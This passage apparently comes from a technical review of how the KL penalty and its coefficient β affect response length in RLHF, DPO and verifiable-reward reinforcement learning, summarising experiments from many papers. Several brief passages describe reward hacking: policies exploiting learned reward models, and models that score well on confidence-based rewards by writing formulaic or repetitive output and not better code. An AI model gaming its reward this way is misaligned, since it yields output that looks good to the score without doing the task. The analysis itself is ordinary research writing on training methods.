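Responses got longer in every run. Tripling β removed most of the increase on WebGPT but none of it on RLCD, and it lowered the reward on WebGPT, RLCD and Stack. The Stack lengths are not very informative because sampling stopped at 256 tokens, and nearly every response after PPO must have reached that limit.

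*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar growth in a commercial system. The 32-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and to 411 with DPO. Responses grew even though Hou and colleagues had balanced the reward model's training data so that, at each difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. They write that all their trained models produced longer responses, but their own figures show that the 6-billion-parameter model's average fell from 255 tokens to 237 with PPO. With DPO, it rose to 428.

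### A reward model that favors length

The growth is what the reward-tilted optimum predicts if the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. Suppose each extra token adds a to the reward, the reverse of a step cost. If the reference model has a constant chance of stopping and a mean length of 300 tokens, the best mean lengths are:

| β | Reward adds 0.0002 per token | Reward subtracts 0.0002 per token |
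|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 747 | 188 |
| 0.2 | 428 | 231 |
| 1 | 319 | 283 |

Raising β shortens responses in the middle column and lengthens them in the last one. In both cases the mean moves towards 300.

Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models favored length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favored longer responses less strongly, with the longer response winning 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons. To see how much of PPO's gain came from length, they sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and measured how far the reward rose within each band. Only 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT came within bands, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

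These numbers allow a rough estimate of a. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.70 while responses grew by 130 tokens, which gives about 0.005 per token. On RLCD, counting only the part of the gain that came from length, it is about 0.02. Dividing by β converts the bonus to nats, so that it can be set against the drift d. The best stopping probability for a drifted policy becomes

q = 1 − (1 − p) · e^(a/β − d)

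and responses are longer than the reference model's whenever a/β is greater than d.

| β | Bonus per token on WebGPT, in nats | Bonus per token on RLCD, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

If drift was in the range that Huan and colleagues measured in a different model, 0.019 to 0.084 nats, the KL penalty could cancel the bonus on WebGPT at β = 0.12, but not on RLCD at either coefficient. That fits the lengths Singhal and colleagues observed, so it may well have penalized extra steps on WebGPT. The fit is only rough, because a constant bonus as large as RLCD's would push responses to the length limit, and they stopped far short of it.

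Changing the reward model tests the cause more directly. Singhal and colleagues trained one on harmlessness, where a brief refusal often scores well. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make responses longer. On Stack, they balanced the preference data by length, which lowered the correlation from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened responses from the starting model's 203 tokens to 148. On RLCD, the same balancing left the correlation at 0.62, and PPO still lengthened responses from 59 tokens to 82.

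They also tried replacing the reward model with a score based only on length, 1 − |T/L − 1|, which is highest when the response length T equals the target of L tokens.

| Data set | Starting length | Target L | Length with KL penalty | Length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 156 | 118 | 167 |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 252 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 120 | 98 | 163 |

With the penalty, responses on WebGPT and RLCD stayed between the starting length and the target. The optimum at β = 0.04 should be much closer to the target than these responses were, because on WebGPT the multiplier exp(r/β) shrinks by a factor of e for every six tokens of distance from the target. Training may have ended too early to reach the optimum. Drift is another possible reason, since each token short of the WebGPT target lowers the reward by 1/156 of a point, and the penalty for a drift of 0.16 nats per token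 would cancel the gain from adding a token.

The penalty also affected quality on RLCD. Language-model judges preferred the responses of the model trained with it to the starting model's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the model trained without it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive text, which is an easy way to reach a target length.

### Direct preference optimization

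DPO starts from the same penalized objective but skips both the reward model and the sampling. If the policy is already the optimum for some reward, the formula for π* can be solved for that reward:

r(x, y) = β · Σ ln [π(y_t|s_t) / ρ(y_t|s_t)] + β · ln Z

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. For each pair in the preference data, the loss is

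−ln σ(implicit reward of the preferred response − implicit reward of the rejected one)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability that the first response wins. If the summed log-ratios are 6 and −4 nats, the difference at β = 0.1 is 1, and the probability is 73 per cent.

The sum in the implicit reward is the summed K1 that PPO subtracts as a penalty. The implicit reward adds it instead, because an optimal policy has made each response more probable exactly as far as its reward justifies. At the optimum, r minus the penalty therefore equals β · ln Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt. A long response may have a large penalty, but its reward is larger by the same amount, so shortening it gains nothing.

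Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied length under DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for the dialogues, and 38 against 35 for the summaries), but the DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. The paper tested β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and larger values gave shorter responses.

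DPO never subtracts a penalty from the score of a response the policy has written, so this is not a step cost, although it looks like one. The coefficient β instead sets how far the policy must move to account for a preference. A win probability of 73 per cent requires a difference of 10 nats between the summed log-ratios at β = 0.1, but only 2 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, including in response length.

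Park and colleagues also tested whether length is a proxy for KL, and found only a weak correlation. They added a penalty on length itself to the objective, equal to α times the number of tokens. In the DPO loss, this becomes a separate term, α times the difference in length between the two responses. With this term, models trained at low β wrote responses as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, yet their KL from the reference was higher. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were also higher, by nearly 20 per cent on dialogue and nearly 15 per cent on summaries. If KL mainly measured length, responses of equal length should have had similar KLs.

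In another comparison, at β = 0.1 on the dialogues, the run with the length term ended with less than 40 per cent of ordinary DPO's KL and little more than half its response length. So a policy can have a high KL even when its responses are short, and it can also lower its KL by not padding them.

Park and colleagues trace the long responses to the implicit reward. Its correlation with length was little or none on the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on the models' own responses. They interpret this as a length bias that appears outside the training data. Part of the effect may come from the policy's drift away from the reference model. On the policy's own responses, the implicit reward averages β times the sequence KL, so if the policy drifts by d nats at every token, the reward grows by β·d per token whether or not training has produced a preference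 for longer responses.

### Summing over responses of unequal length

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that summing per-token log-ratios makes DPO depend on length. A longer response contributes more terms, so they say the comparison overstates the preferred response's reward when it is the longer of the two and understates it when it is the shorter. Their method, SamPO, draws the same number of tokens at random from each response and sums only those tokens' log-ratios.

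Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the policy has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 nats. The increases sum to 2 and 1 nats. Under DPO, the difference counts as evidence that the model has learned the preference, even though every token's log-probability rose equally. SamPO would give a difference of zero. DPO's arithmetic is correct, because the policy has raised the probability of the longer response by a larger factor. But when the two responses differ in length, a uniform change can look like a learned preference.

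This effect isn't a penalty for extra steps, because it can go either way. If the policy had lowered every log-probability by 0.01 instead, the longer response would look worse. The effect also requires DPO to compare the sums for two responses. Lu and colleagues call it a drawback unique to DPO, because a reward model in RLHF gives each response a single score.

They also argue that pairs with overstated rewards contribute more to training. Their gradient formula works against this, because it gives a pair less weight as the difference in implicit reward grows. However, a longer preferred response gives the update more tokens to make more probable.

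To test the claim, they took 27,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was always longer and 27,000 in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set. Before this training, its average score on five benchmarks was 49.7. DPO raised it to 51.0 on the first set but lowered it to 40.6 on the second, where SamPO kept it at 49.7. The sum clearly matters on such data. But selecting pairs by length also changes whether training favors long or short responses, so the sum does not explain all of the difference in results between the two sets.

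The effect of SamPO on response length was inconsistent:

| Model and data | Tokens with DPO | Tokens with SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, general instructions | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general instructions | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 54 | 70 |

Tulu's responses started at 262 tokens, so SamPO removed less than a third of the growth. Llama's started at 421, so ordinary DPO had not lengthened them. If the sum always favoured longer responses, ordinary DPO should have lengthened Llama's too.

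### Raising β and penalizing length

Singhal and colleagues also compared a higher β with an explicit length penalty. On RLCD, both runs reached a reward of 5.2, but responses averaged 97 tokens with β = 0.12 and 72 with the length penalty. Only RLCD allows this comparison, because the length penalty kept the reward from rising during training on the other two data sets. Still, if raising β were equivalent to penalizing length more heavily, it should have shortened the RLCD responses too.

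*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the result that multiplying the whole reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by that constant. Tripling β is therefore like cutting the reward to a third, which weakens the incentive to be helpful or accurate as well as the incentive to write more. A length penalty, by contrast, directly changes only the incentive to write more.

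A length penalty can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at β = 0.02 and subtracted 0, 0.04 or 0.08 from the reward for every token. The length penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write out the answer. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so RL with the KL penalty alone did not cause these changes.

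At β = 0.02, a drift of 0.05 nats on an extra token would add a KL penalty of 0.001, one fortieth of the smaller explicit length penalty.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that T-Tech trained for its internal applications. For general requests, T-Tech used GRPO with a reward model, added a penalty based on the length of a larger model's response to the same prompt, and raised the KL coefficient, β, to limit drift. Average response length fell from 1,332 tokens to 1,261 on a public Russian benchmark and rose from 259 to 286 on the company's own. Because T-Tech made both changes together, the effect of the higher β on length can't be separated from that of the length penalty.

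The reward model still affected response length. When Tsymboi and colleagues replaced it with one trained partly on in-house preferences, responses on the company's benchmark averaged 362 tokens instead of 286, with no gain in quality, but the average on the public benchmark stayed at 1,261.

A higher β therefore keeps response length near the reference model's. In most of these experiments the reward favored longer responses, so staying near the reference meant staying shorter. A penalty on each extra step would also make responses shorter. The two explanations make opposite predictions when the reward favors shorter responses. The Stack run with balanced preferences, where PPO shortened responses from 203 tokens to 148, would be a good test. Tripling β in that run should make responses longer if β keeps length near the reference, but even shorter if β penalizes each extra step.

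## Which verifiable-reward recipes shrink or drop the penalty, and why

When a program checks the answers, developers often use a much smaller KL penalty than in preference-based training, or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model, and R1, which it also fine-tuned on examples. Both runs used β = 0.001, one fortieth of the value in most of Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

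Other groups soon published recipes with no KL term. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applies a modified GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models from the same family with plain PPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Among the recipes it covers, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 omit the term, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it.

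Later recipes also set the KL penalty differently. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses a tenth of DeepSeek's coefficient, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength by subject. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between tool calls, includes the KL term in its objective but sets β to zero.

| Recipe | Date | β | Placement | Reference reset | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
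| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | 0.001 | Loss | Every 400 steps | Resets balance exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | None | None needed | A long-reasoning policy can move far from its start |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | 0 | None | None needed | Better accuracy and stability in tests; less computing and tuning |
| Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo | 2025 | 0 | None | None needed | Strong results without the term |
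| Skywork-OR1 | 2025 | 0 | None | None needed | With the term, accuracy stalled |
| Light-R1, Logic-RL | 2025 | Above 0 | Loss | – | Large improvements with the term |
| *Through the Valley* | June 2025 | 0.0001 | Loss | – | Follows DeepSeek-R1's general set-up |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies, sometimes 0 | Loss | – | A weak penalty or none can work better for maths |
| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | 0 | None in effect | None needed | Starts from a model fine-tuned on reasoning |

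(The entries for Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo, Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and Logic-RL rely on the survey, which does not list their coefficients.)

### How far a reasoning policy has to move

*DAPO* drops the KL term, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary when a model learns long reasoning. RLHF is meant to change a model's behavior while keeping it close to where it started, but learning long reasoning can take it far away. The paper doesn't test this argument. Its main comparison adds techniques to plain GRPO one at a time, raising accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30 to 50 per cent, but removing the KL term is not one of those techniques.

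The argument for dropping the penalty is also incomplete. The penalty matters more the farther the policy moves from the reference model, so the argument depends on whether good reasoning requires a large move. In principle, a very small one is enough. R1-Zero started with an accuracy of 15.6 per cent on AIME 2024. If a reference model solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, restricting it to its correct responses gives a model that always solves the problem and is only ln(1/0.156) = 1.9 nats away. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that move is 0.0019.

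Trained networks move much further than this. At the drift Huan and colleagues measured on maths, a 5,000-token answer accumulates 420 nats. The better argument for dropping the penalty may therefore be that training can't reach the nearby optimum without a lot of incidental drift, and that penalising this drift also slows the useful changes.

### Checkers and reward models

In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to the texts on which the reward model is reliable. A program that compares an answer with a known solution is less likely to become unreliable on unfamiliar texts. It still makes mistakes, but developers can often fix those directly. ByteDance's team, for example, rewrote maths questions so that every answer was an integer, because software often misreads more complicated formulas.

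DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests in R1's final stage, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking (over-optimization). DeepSeek kept most of its earlier settings, so the KL coefficient β was probably still 0.001. If so, a coefficient that small did not prevent the hacking, and removing the penalty loses little protection.

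None of these recipes tests this reason in isolation. That would require training the same model against a checker and against a reward model, each with and without the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* offers some indirect support. DeepSeek trained that model on reasoning, agent and general tasks together, and found that the best penalty strength depended on the domain. The paper says that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in maths, but it reports this as an observation from practice, without figures.

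### The cost of the reference model

The penalty requires a frozen reference model to process every sampled token. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter a frozen copy takes up 671 gigabytes. DeepSeek's software loads the reference model to process a batch, then moves it out of GPU memory to make room for training. This keeps memory use manageable but adds work to every batch.

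Hu and colleagues say that dropping the KL penalty makes training faster, uses less compute, and leaves one less coefficient to tune. These are real advantages, but they justify dropping the penalty only if it does little good.

Hu and colleagues did test that by training a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of KL in the loss and KL in the reward, and comparing accuracy on two maths benchmarks and a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with neither was the most stable and gave the best average accuracy. In a separate experiment with a Llama 3.1 model, they again got the best results without KL in the loss. They also report that the penalty in the reward significantly affected reasoning in early experiments. This is good evidence against the coefficients they used, but a much smaller coefficient might have done no harm.

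### The Skywork-OR1 experiment

According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Skywork-OR1 added KL to the loss while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The policy's KL from the reference quickly fell towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off, so Skywork-OR1 dropped the term.

A model can improve while its KL is low. The 1.9 nats calculated above is less than 0.0004 nats per token when spread over 5,000 tokens. But when the KL falls during training, the pull towards the reference model is stronger than the push from the reward.

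GRPO's scoring could contribute to this. When all responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, each one scores the group's average, so the reward has no effect on the update and only the KL term changes the policy. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with only right answers kept rising during training. DAPO and Skywork-OR1 discard such groups, and Zhang and colleagues report that one motive was the instability a KL term could cause there.

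Skywork's starting model already wrote long chains of reasoning, so the distance between a base model and a reasoning model can't explain the result. The result is also the clearest sign that a KL term in the loss can stop progress. But without the value of β, we can't tell how small the coefficient would have had to be to do no harm.

### Response length as a motive

Longer responses are not the main stated reason for dropping the KL term in any of these recipes. Hu and colleagues treat growth in length as a success and mention it when they compare runs with and without KL, but the practical reasons they list are stability, accuracy, speed and simplicity.

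*DeepSeek-R1* comes closest to citing length as a reason to shrink or drop the penalty. It argues that because PPO puts the penalty in the reward and maximizes the cumulative reward, it "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so keep responses from growing. This is an argument for moving the penalty into the loss, as GRPO does, and DeepSeek did keep a penalty there. The argument is correct if the policy has drifted from the reference model on the tokens it would add, but not if the two match on those tokens.

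DeepSeek gives no length measurements to support the remark, only a performance comparison of PPO and GRPO on maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual λ of 0.95. This parameter controls how directly the final reward affects the scores of early tokens. Raising it to 1 nearly closed the gap, so the gap had more to do with λ than with any effect of the penalty on length.

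DeepSeek later corrected the KL term in GRPO's loss so that its gradient is correct for each next-token distribution. The corrected term still treats the prefix as fixed, so it does not penalize continuing.

Developers control length by changing the reward directly. DAPO does not penalize responses of up to 16,384 tokens, then subtracts 1/4,096 for each further token until the penalty reaches 1. For a KL penalty in the reward with β = 0.001 to reduce the reward by as much per token, a policy would need to drift by 0.24 nats per token, about three times what Huan and colleagues measured on maths. DeepSeek-V3.2 also has an explicit length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek reduced that penalty for Speciale, a version intended to reason at greater length.

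*DLER* (2025), a recipe for shorter reasoning, also leaves the KL term out of its formula "for simplicity" and relies on length penalties. A recipe like this would have good reason to keep the KL term if it usefully penalized extra steps.

### Old samples and lost variety

The best evidence for keeping a penalty comes from asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy. This avoids waiting, but the responses come from policy versions that are several updates old.

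Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver builds a target number from a given set of numbers. They used β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples. Training was unstable without a penalty. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized it, but K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward did not. Runs with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, at asynchrony level 10, followed the same pattern. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward again produced the more accurate model.

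Using the K3 estimator of KL in the loss doesn't penalize extra tokens, yet it stabilized training too, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on penalizing length.

The penalty's benefit may not depend on the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small experiments that train models from scratch, so there is no original model to stay close to. The penalty, with β = 0.04, measures distance from the version of the policy that generated the batch. Without it, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of each sequence. The paper attributes the benefit to keeping the policy close to its data while training reuses the same batch several times.

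DeepSeek-V3.2 also guards against old samples by dropping the reward term for a below-average response if the policy has moved too far from the version that generated it. It averages that distance over the response's tokens, so length alone does not make a response more likely to exceed the threshold.

Hu and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch, so they always trained on samples from the current policy. This may be one reason they didn't need a KL penalty. But DAPO made 16 updates per batch without a penalty, so training on moderately old samples doesn't always require one.

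Preserving variety is another reason to keep the term, though the evidence is mixed. In tests by Yao and colleagues, using K3 in the loss raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@16 on AIME 2025 but lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's. ByteDance's team saw variety disappear in early runs, with some groups of responses becoming nearly identical. They responded by loosening PPO's clipping limit on probability increases, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

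### What a reference reset does

A reset copies the current policy into the reference model. Both models then assign the same probability to every token, so the penalty returns to zero. In the earlier example, a 5,000-token answer with 420 nats of drift would have a penalty of 0.42 at β = 0.001 just before a reset and zero just after.

DeepSeek reset the reference model because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, enough for 25 resets, with a 26th due at the end.

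Each reset also makes the policy's current response length the new free baseline. Suppose the original model has a small constant chance of stopping and a mean length of 1,000 tokens, and the policy doubles its mean length three times, with a reset after each doubling:

| Mean length in tokens | KL from the original model, in nats | KL from the latest reference, before the reset | After the reset |
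|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 4.92 | 0.31 | 0 |

After the third reset, it is shortening that costs something. Returning to 1,000 tokens would add 1.2 nats.

Resets weaken the penalty in another way. If training reached the optimum before every reset, each stage would multiply the probability of a response by exp(r/β) again. After n stages the policy would be

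π_n(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/β) / Z_n

where ρ is the original reference model and Z_n makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum for a coefficient of β/n. With β = 0.001 and 26 stages, the effective coefficient would be about 0.00004. Responses with equal rewards would still keep their original proportions, so resets don't favor longer responses at the optimum. In real training, they allow drift that earned no reward to become permanent.

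Resetting the reference model to the current policy can preserve bad habits. R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages within a response, and a reference model reset to a copy of it would do the same, so the KL penalty would not correct the problem. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the proportion of words in the target language.

Some recipes compare the policy only with a recent version of itself. According to the survey, the penalty in Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, is the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the version that generated the batch. This is like resetting the reference for every batch. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

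### What limits the policy when β is zero

Without a KL penalty, how far the policy moves still depends on the clipping range, the learning rate and the number of updates. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the same token can reach about 0.0128. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 22 batches with the usual limit and at least 16 with DAPO's.

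Clipping can be much looser than this. DeepSeek used a range of 10 in R1's first RL stage, which lets a probability ratio rise to 11 and sets no lower limit. With one update per batch, as in the runs of Hu and colleagues, clipping has no effect because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the responses. The main limits on how far the policy could move in those runs were a learning rate of one millionth and, for the largest model, about 1,200 updates.

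These settings limit how fast the policy changes, but not how far it ends up from the original model. Suppose a policy has a small constant chance of stopping at each token, and each batch lowers that chance by a fifth, about as far as a clipping range of 0.2 would encourage. Mean length then grows by a quarter per batch and is more than ten times the original after 11 batches. The learning rate would normally make this growth much slower, but no term would pull the length back towards the original model's. Only the cap on response length and any explicit length penalty would still limit it.

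## What happens to response length when the penalty is removed

Removing the KL penalty allows response length to change, but does not necessarily increase it. A direct test is to train the same model with and without the penalty, or at different penalty strengths, and compare response lengths.

Four papers remove the penalty. Hu and colleagues trained on maths and reasoning problems with Open-Reasoner-Zero, and Zhang and colleagues trained on competition maths with their KL-regularized policy gradients. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, taught a model to reason before translating. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, used programming problems but rewarded the model for its own confidence instead of for working code.

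| Comparison | Model | β | Placement | Length cap in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 and a value not given | Loss, reward or neither | Not given |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 and 0.01 | Loss | 1,024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Apparently Qwen3-4B | 0.0001 and 0.001 | Loss | 8,192 |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 and 0.005 | Not given | 8,192 |

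As in RLHF, only runs where training shortens responses can distinguish a per-step penalty from a pull towards the reference model. A per-step penalty would speed up the shortening, while the pull would slow it.

### Runs in which responses grew

Of the four comparisons, only the one by Hu and colleagues is known to include KL in the reward. They used PPO with γ and λ both at 1, so with KL in the reward, continuing a response can reduce its total reward if the policy has drifted from the reference model. They report that the average length of responses to the training problems grew best with no KL term in either the reward or the loss.

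Response length also grew less with KL in the loss, which doesn't penalize the model for continuing, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of such a penalty. To do that, we would need to see shorter responses with KL in the reward than with KL in the loss at a comparable strength, and the paper doesn't give the coefficients.

Slower learning could explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues say that both kinds of KL term slowed training, and in their recipe length rises with reward. In one run without KL, length and reward both began rising faster at around step 680. Suppose responses start at 600 tokens and grow by 2 tokens per step, and that adding a KL term halves the speed of all learning. After 500 steps, responses average 1,600 tokens without the term and 1,100 with it. But the slower run reaches 1,600 tokens at step 1,000, with the same accuracy the faster run had at step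 500, so the term has only delayed the growth. Comparing runs at equal accuracy instead of equal steps would separate this delay from any direct effect of the term on length.

The same paper also describes what a real time cost does. With γ below 1, responses got shorter and the model struggled to improve.

The translation experiment gives better evidence that the penalty itself restrains length. Feng and colleagues trained with GRPO on 13,130 sentence pairs in batches of 8, or about 1,640 steps. The reward was 1 plus a score from COMETKiwi, a network that estimates translation quality, for a correctly formatted response and −3 for a badly formatted one. They ran the comparison three times. Without the penalty (β = 0), average response length first fell, then fluctuated and trended upward. They conclude that the penalty restricts how much response length can change.

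Without a KL penalty, responses first got shorter and later grew. Feng and colleagues attribute the early drop to the model mastering the required format and translating directly instead of breaking each sentence into pieces. As responses grew, the reasoning included more analysis of meaning.

That extra analysis earned very little. Large quality gains came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much. In a separate test, a model trained to translate without reasoning first did about as well as one trained to reason:

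| COMETKiwi score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 70.81 | 70.78 |
| English to Chinese | 69.43 | 69.62 |

Slower learning is therefore a less likely explanation here. The penalty restrained length without holding back the gains in quality.

A small penalty can have this effect when length hardly matters to the reward. After GRPO's normalization, eight translations scoring between 0.700 and 0.707 can produce updates as large as eight scoring between 0.5 and 0.9. Small differences in quality can then push length up on one prompt and down on the next. The KL penalty is weak at β = 0.01, but it consistently pulls the policy toward the reference model's stopping probabilities. This could explain why length fluctuated without the penalty, but not why it trended upward.

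The clearest evidence that a KL penalty limits growth in response length comes from Feng and colleagues, who used K3 in the loss, where it does not act as a penalty for extra steps.

Zhang and colleagues compared two non-zero coefficients over 400 training steps. At β = 0.0001, responses were longer and accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was higher than at β = 0.001. They suggest that the longer responses may have helped accuracy. The smaller coefficient could also have let the model learn faster, with responses growing longer because better reasoning took more tokens.

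Their penalty is quite different from the one in RLHF. It uses KL(ρ‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped, and the reference is a recent policy that they replace periodically. If w is the ratio of the policy's probability for a token to the reference model's, the KL part of that token's weight is

−β(w − 1)

Even when a token has become ten times as probable as under the reference, this weight is only −0.009 at β = 0.001 and −0.0009 at β = 0.0001, while rewards are on the order of 1. Small weights can add up over a long training run, but with effects this small, ordinary variation between runs is a serious alternative explanation.

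Another run by Zhang and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that the KL penalty discourages extra steps. When they stopped replacing the reference model, accuracy recovered and responses were longer. Without resets, a policy can drift further from its reference, so a penalty on drift should grow and favor shorter responses. The output also became much less varied in this run, so keeping the reference fixed affected more than just length.

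### Runs in which responses shrank

Jin and colleagues tested four rewards computed from the model's own probabilities. One is the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, and the other three measure confidence in different ways. All four average over the response's tokens, so the model has two easy ways to score well without writing better code. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.3. The model can replace it with a short, formulaic answer averaging −0.05, or it can add 900 tokens of predictable repetition at −0.01 each, which brings the average to −0.039.

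Both outcomes appeared in training. The table gives the average response lengths near the end of the runs, which all started from a model whose responses averaged about 7,300 tokens.

| Reward | β = 0 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform distribution) | 607 at step 200 | 1,460 at step 80 |
| Token entropy (low uncertainty about the next token) | 8,100 at step 160 | 1,038 |
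| Trajectory entropy (average log-probability) | 8,000 at step 170 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity (gap between the top two tokens) | 8,180 at step 150 | 1,170 |

With the self-certainty reward, the run with the KL penalty ended with longer responses, whereas the penalty would have shortened them if it discouraged extra steps. The table exaggerates the difference because the runs ended at different training steps. Without the penalty, responses were already under 1,000 tokens by training step 90, so at comparable points responses were perhaps a few hundred tokens longer with the penalty. Jin and colleagues also found longer responses with the penalty when they used this reward on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of about 16,000 tokens.

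In the other three rows, the penalty seems to remove about 7,000 tokens. Jin and colleagues conclude that it kept the model from running on to the length cap. Such an effect would also fit poorly with a simple pull towards the reference model, because the penalized runs ended much further from the starting length than the unpenalized ones.

The timing of the measurements offers a better explanation. In the main results, responses from all four unpenalized methods had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100. If these are the same runs as in the table, responses from three of the methods lengthened only later. The penalized runs may have ended before their responses could lengthen. Runs without a KL penalty also ended with short responses when the sampling temperature was changed or fewer responses were drawn per prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the penalty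 prevented the growth.

Jin and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO and a real check of whether the code worked, again without a KL penalty. The average response fell from about 7,300 tokens at the start to about 5,300 at step 100. With three passes over each batch and a looser clipping limit, the average fell to about 3,600 and accuracy was higher. Responses can therefore get shorter during a verifiable-reward run with no KL term. The likely reason is the cap of 8,192 tokens. Because the starting average was close to the cap, many responses must have been cut off before they reached an answer, so finishing sooner earned more reward.

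*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports another case of pressure towards brevity. A KL penalty slowed the model's response to an explicit length penalty, as a pull towards the reference would. In runs with neither penalty, the final preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. We might expect this if the reward hardly distinguishes between the wordings. With so much variation between seeds, comparing one run with the KL penalty to one without it could show almost any effect.

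### Other causes of longer and shorter responses

Most other settings were the same in both runs of each KL comparison, as far as the papers describe them. But those settings still determine whether responses get longer or shorter when the penalty is weaker.

One is the division of the reward term by response length. Zhang and colleagues write out GRPO's original loss, in which each response's contribution is an average over its tokens. For normalized scores of +1 and −1, the weights on each token are:

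| Response | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Dividing each response's score by its length tends to lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones. The tokens in a long wrong answer each get a smaller negative weight, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the answer is right, a shorter response gives each token a larger positive weight. The positive and negative scores in a group add up to zero, so average length can rise or fall.

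Dr. GRPO removes this division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* makes a related argument about PPO, where spreading a negative reward over more tokens reduces the average loss. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* addresses length bias in a method that weights whole responses.

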